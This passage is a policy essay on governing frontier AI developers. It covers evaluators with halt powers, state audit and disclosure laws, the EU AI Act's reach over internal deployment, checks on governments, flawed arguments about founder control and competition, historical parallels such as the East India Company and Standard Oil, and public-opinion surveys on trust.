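Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay the evaluators from a common fund, so that no company paid the people who examine it. A contract would let the evaluators halt a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. Only the limit on agents would apply to a finished model that the company kept to itself. To prevent secret use by a few leaders, the contract would also need rules on who may use such a model and who can see the records of its use.

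A supervisor with strong powers may fail to use them. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many measures against it, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. An evaluator with the right to halt an AI company's work would face similar doubts about using it, and perhaps should practise on a small decision first.

### Illinois's audits

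Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits as well as the kind of disclosure that California demands. An audit makes it harder for a company to claim falsely that it follows its safety rules. But the auditor has the right only to examine and report, not to halt the company's work. A report may lead someone else to act, through a lawsuit, a new law or a board decision.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed something similar in June 2026. Each frontier developer would hire at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. Publication would make it harder for the developer to hide bad findings, though the developer would still choose the evaluator.

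Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. He had backed the Illinois bill and similar ones in California and New York, but in June he called for a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He based the proposal on the American aviation regulator, which inspects aircraft before they enter service. Such an agency would formally pass the authority-to-stop test, but the aviation regulator let Boeing do much of the checking of its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

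An inspection before release would also come too late to prevent abuse inside the company. Other industries need permission earlier. An American company that wants to test-market a new chemical must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that the chemical will not pose an unreasonable risk, and must then keep to limits on the quantity and the number of people exposed. A comparable rule for AI would require a company to get approval before using its most capable models for its own research.

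### The European Union

The EU comes closest to having an outside body with the power to stop a frontier company. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and require its developer to restrict it in the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a company that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Rosenbacke and colleagues would not count on this power until the Commission had used or tested it.

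It is less clear whether the Commission could stop internal deployment. Stix and colleagues point out that the Act also applies when a company supplies an AI system "for own use" in the EU, which could include internal deployment there. But one of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, exempts a model from the duties on models if its developer uses it purely for internal processes. The exemption does not apply if the model is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights.

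An attempt to seize power would affect people's rights, so it should fall outside the exemption. But the Commission would first have to learn about it. Even then, an order to withdraw the model from the European market would not stop it from running in a data centre in Texas.

### Checks on governments

Most of these checks apply to companies, although a head of government starts with more power than any founder. The AI Act does not cover systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's and Illinois's rules apply to developers, and the evaluators have been promised access to companies.

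Soldiers and officials can still refuse illegal orders, but AI might replace them. Legislators could limit that replacement by law while the government still needs their approval for it. For example, they could require that certain orders pass through several people, or that military AI refuse to act against the country's elected institutions.

Legislators can also stop a public AI programme by refusing to fund it, but only if they know it exists. Few legislators knew about the Manhattan Project. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every government programme using frontier AI keep a record of who made each important decision. The government could classify the record's contents but not its existence.

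## Which common arguments fail, whichever side uses them?

People who argue in public about who should control AI seldom hold founders and governments to the same standard. Both sides often use reasoning that would fail even if their facts were right, though most of these arguments have a more modest version that is sound.

### Comparing one side's ideal with the other's reality

In March 2026 Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic. He said that decisions about military customers should be "in the hands of the people", and that anyone who disagrees wants a "corporatocracy" (Fortune, 2026). He was comparing a real company with a government in which the people decide. But the order against Anthropic came from a defence secretary appointed by the president, in a dispute over uses that Congress had neither banned nor expressly permitted.

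David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to Trump, made the opposite mistake in August 2026 when he called a proposed AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He compared government at its worst with a market whose failures he left out. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. A restaurant costs far less to start than an AI company, so this shows only that regulation and competition can coexist.

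Supporters of public ownership differ in how much they idealise the state. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the two companies to become national laboratories "under democratic control" if they fail financially. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that public ownership does not guarantee democracy.

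People's Policy Project (2026), a think tank that supports public ownership, points out that Trump used the government's power over U.S. Steel to keep a plant in Illinois open, and concludes that even a bad president is not much of a worry. What a president has actually done is the right kind of evidence, but this is a single mild case, and the same administration barred military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

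A fair comparison involves the same failure in both kinds of institution. For example, if the head of an AI laboratory wanted to use it against his critics, whether he was a founder or an official, we would need to know who could refuse to help him and how soon anyone could remove him.

### Trusting the founder

According to Schneier and Sanders, the founders of OpenAI, and later those of Anthropic, claimed that only their own lab could be trusted to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Critics of founders also tend to argue about character. The trial of Musk's case against Altman spent weeks on whether the men running AI companies are trustworthy.

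An opinion of Altman's character, good or bad, doesn't settle how much power his job should carry. Whether or not he is honest, his successor would have the same powers and might be dishonest. Henry Ford died in 1947, but his family still has about 40% of the votes at Ford with less than 2% of the stock, according to Michelotti. Even if each leader of a company had a 90% chance of being trustworthy, the chance that five in a row were trustworthy would be only 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

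A leader's good character is a poor reason to give them power that nobody can take back. Character matters for decisions that outsiders cannot see, and a board should consider it when choosing a chief executive. It may matter a great deal if the most important decisions about AI come in the next few years, while the present leaders are still in charge. But people who would trust Amodei or Musk with permanent control could ask whether they would accept the other in his place.

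### Counting companies

David Sacks wrote on 9 August 2025 that "we have 5 major American companies vigorously competing on frontier models," in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He concluded that AI had so far avoided a monopoly, and that having several strong companies makes it harder for business and government to work together to censor people. He added that the market might still shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ends.

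The number of AI companies is a poor measure of how free a particular person is. Sacks was right that no single model was pulling away from the rest, and that was still true a year later. But suppose ten employers screen job applicants with software from five vendors, and all five vendors use the same company's model. If the model marks an applicant down, all ten employers could reject her, and she had no say in which software or model they used.

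A small number of companies doesn't prove domination either. Two may be enough to keep prices down if customers can switch easily, and a newcomer may overtake both. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) gives the example of Google, which arrived after other companies seemed to have won the search market, though a newcomer to frontier AI would need far more money than Google did.

A more useful measure is how many independent decisions would have to go wrong before someone is harmed. That number may be five for a customer facing a price rise, but it is one for the job applicant and for the victims of a dangerous model that any of the five companies might release.

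### From shareholders' votes to the public's rights

In *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, a May 2026 column, Whitehead objects that supervoting shares in effect silence investors, then warns that the stakes for humanity are high. Both statements may be true, but the second does not follow from the first without some reason to think investors would use their votes to protect humanity. Whitehead's own example suggests they might not, since most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis met the criteria for good governance on paper.

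Defenders of founder control also need more than the argument that investors agreed to it, because investors can agree only for themselves, and some of them barely had a choice. Whitehead points to a new Nasdaq rule that lets a very large company join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days instead of three months. Funds that track the index then have to buy the company's shares almost at once. Someone with a pension in such a fund may own part of SpaceX without having decided to accept Musk's control.

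Large pension funds can sometimes have a financial reason to vote for safety. Suppose an AI company would make an extra $1 billion by skipping safety tests, and the resulting cyberattacks would cost other listed companies $3 billion. A fund that owns 1% of every company would gain $10 million and lose $30 million, so it should vote for the tests. Public pension funds are leading the investors who want time limits on supervoting shares, according to Whitehead. But this reasoning covers only damage that lowers the value of the fund's other shares, not losses that never appear in a company's accounts, such as harm to voters whom a model misleads.

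### "Someone worse will build it"

Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an October 2026 Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Schneier and Sanders say the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic reasoned similarly about companies such as Google and Meta.

This argument can be right, but only under certain conditions. Suppose a careful developer and a worse one could each build a dangerous system. Let *p* be the chance that the worse developer succeeds if the careful one stays out, and *q* the chance that it gets there first if the careful one joins the race. *W* is the harm to expect from the worse developer's system and *C* the harm to expect from the careful one's. If both race, one of them will build the system. Joining then does less harm than staying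 out if

*qW* + (1 − *q*)*C* < *pW*.

With *p* at 80%, *q* at 50%, *W* at 100 and *C* at 40, the expected harm is 70 if the careful developer joins and 80 if it stays out, so it should join. If competition makes it careless and *C* rises to 70, the expected harm of joining rises to 85 and it should stay out. It should also stay out if *C* is still 40 but *p*, the worse developer's chance of succeeding alone, is only 60%, because the expected harm of staying out is then 60.

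A careful developer that joins the race to keep a worse one from winning needs good evidence that the worse one would probably succeed if it stayed out, that joining would greatly reduce that rival's chance of being first, and that it can stay careful under pressure. It also needs to have ruled out better options, such as an agreement that neither will build the system.

Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months, so a Chinese company would probably soon build whatever an American company declined to. But American companies' progress also helps their followers catch up. These companies have a mixed record of staying careful. Schneier and Sanders think that market incentives co-opted both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic did drop its promise to pause. But Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract to keep its limits on military use.

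Circumstances can change after the work has started. Fear of a German bomb helped launch the Manhattan Project, which carried on after Germany surrendered.

Even when the argument holds, it justifies only building the system, not exempting the builder from regulation or giving its founder permanent control. Sacks claims that an AI regulator would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints". As Kahn points out, China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Those rules are much less demanding than testing before release, but they show that a country can regulate AI companies and still compete.

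### Dismissing people who profit

Sacks also accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wants rules so demanding that only it could easily follow them. Altman's critics use the same tactic when they answer his warnings about concentrated power by pointing out that he runs one of the most powerful AI companies.

Amodei replied in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest developers and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the laws it has supported do exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, as anyone can check in their texts. Suppose complying with a law costs $10 million a year, which is half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $20 million but only about 0.01% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. Without an exemption, the law would favour Anthropic, as Sacks says. If it exempts the start-up, the remaining worry is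 about medium-sized companies just above the threshold.

Sacks invests in technology, so a rule that disqualifies people with a financial interest would disqualify him too. It would also exclude Luckey, whose company sells weapons to the Pentagon, and most people who have worked at an AI company.

A speaker's interest does matter when nobody else can check the claim, and a claim that costs the speaker money deserves more trust. If a company says its new model is too dangerous to share and would profit from keeping it private, outsiders have good reason to ask for an independent test.

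### The East India Company

Gautam Mukunda compared AI companies with the British East India Company in a 2026 Bloomberg column, after executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind joined national leaders at a G7 summit in France. The East India Company, founded in 1600, minted coins, collected taxes and ran courts. Its army of about 260,000 was roughly twice the size of Britain's. It won the right to tax Bengal in 1765, then raised taxes during a famine that killed at least a million people. In the 1770s, almost a quarter of MPs owned its shares or took its money.

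The British state ended the East India Company's power slowly. The company needed Parliament to renew its charter, and Parliament used the renewals of 1813 and 1833 to take away its trading monopolies. After the Indian uprising of 1857, Britain took over the company's territory and army.

AI companies share the company's interest in buying political influence. Mukunda reports that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, though a co-sponsor of the state's AI safety bill won it. But AI companies have no army, territory or power to tax. The parallel would be closer if a government could no longer collect taxes or fight without one company's AI.

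The East India Company is also a poor example of the dangers of founder control. It had no controlling founder, and from 1773 no shareholder could cast more than four votes, however much stock they owned. Spreading votes among many investors did not protect Bengal. The British government took over in 1858 and ruled India until 1947, but it answered to voters in Britain, so public control did not give Indians power over their rulers either.

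### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil around 1880. It controlled pipelines that its rivals needed and got secret discounts from railways. New oilfields and competitors had reduced its share to roughly two-thirds by 1911, when the Supreme Court upheld an order to break it up.

Standard Oil is more like the owners of AI chips and data centres than the companies that develop models, because anyone with enough chips can download and run an open-weight model, while a refinery could not be copied so easily. But no chip owner has a share close to Standard Oil's 90% of oil refining. Even Google has only about a quarter of AI chips.

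Michelotti notes that Rockefeller kept significant shares in the companies created by the breakup of Standard Oil. The court reduced the power of the business without taking away its founder's stake. Similarly, if a court split Meta into three companies with the same classes of shares, Zuckerberg could control all three.

### Whom does the public trust?

Several surveys have measured opinion on who should control AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) used a panel run by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a much larger survey from the polling company YouGov. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) covered Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) and *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*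 (Fox News) report two Fox News polls. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) compares confidence in government and companies.

| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | "Who would you trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI? (one choice) | "None of the above" came first, then multinational and public-private partnerships |
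| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 | Whom they trust to decide how AI is developed and used | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, state and local government 19%, AI companies 15% |
| Balara | 1,001 registered US voters, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11% |
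| Lundgren and Tallberg | 14,239 adults in seven countries, December 2025 | Which of two hypothetical sets of rules they prefer | Safety over innovation by 12 points; government over company authority by about 3 |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Confidence in government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly | Little or no confidence in government 67%, in companies 59% |
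| Fox News | 1,002 registered US voters, June 2026 | Which is the greater threat to the country's future | Big Tech 52%, big government 47% |

Wording makes a large difference to poll results. The technology industry came first in Balara's poll, but only because the states, Congress and the president were separate options, which together had 61%. AI companies came last in Anthropic's survey on trust. Anthropic had an interest in that survey, and the result it published is unflattering to companies like itself but also supports its case for regulation.

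Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied three features of the rules to measure how much each one affected people's choices. Overall, people slightly preferred government regulation to company self-regulation, a result driven by respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

None of these poll questions compared founders with nonprofit boards or widely held companies, so they don't show whether Americans distrust Meta more than Microsoft. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults, also found that many wanted companies and the government to manage AI together.

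The surveys measure legitimacy, or whether people accept an institution's right to decide. They cannot measure safety, because few people can judge how well a company or an agency tests a model. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* gives the example of genetically modified food. The share of Americans who believed it was safe fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020, although about 88% of scientists in one survey considered it safe.

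In Pew's figures, trust also appears to depend partly on who is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%. Among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Both groups were judging the same government, so a change in its ability to regulate AI can't explain both shifts.

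Legitimacy still matters. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, public opposition led Germany to close all its nuclear power plants, so even a well-run technology may not survive if the public rejects the people in charge of it. People who have to live with a risk also have some claim to choose who manages it, even if they choose badly. But public trust in a regulator or company doesn't show how well it tests models or catches dangerous ones.
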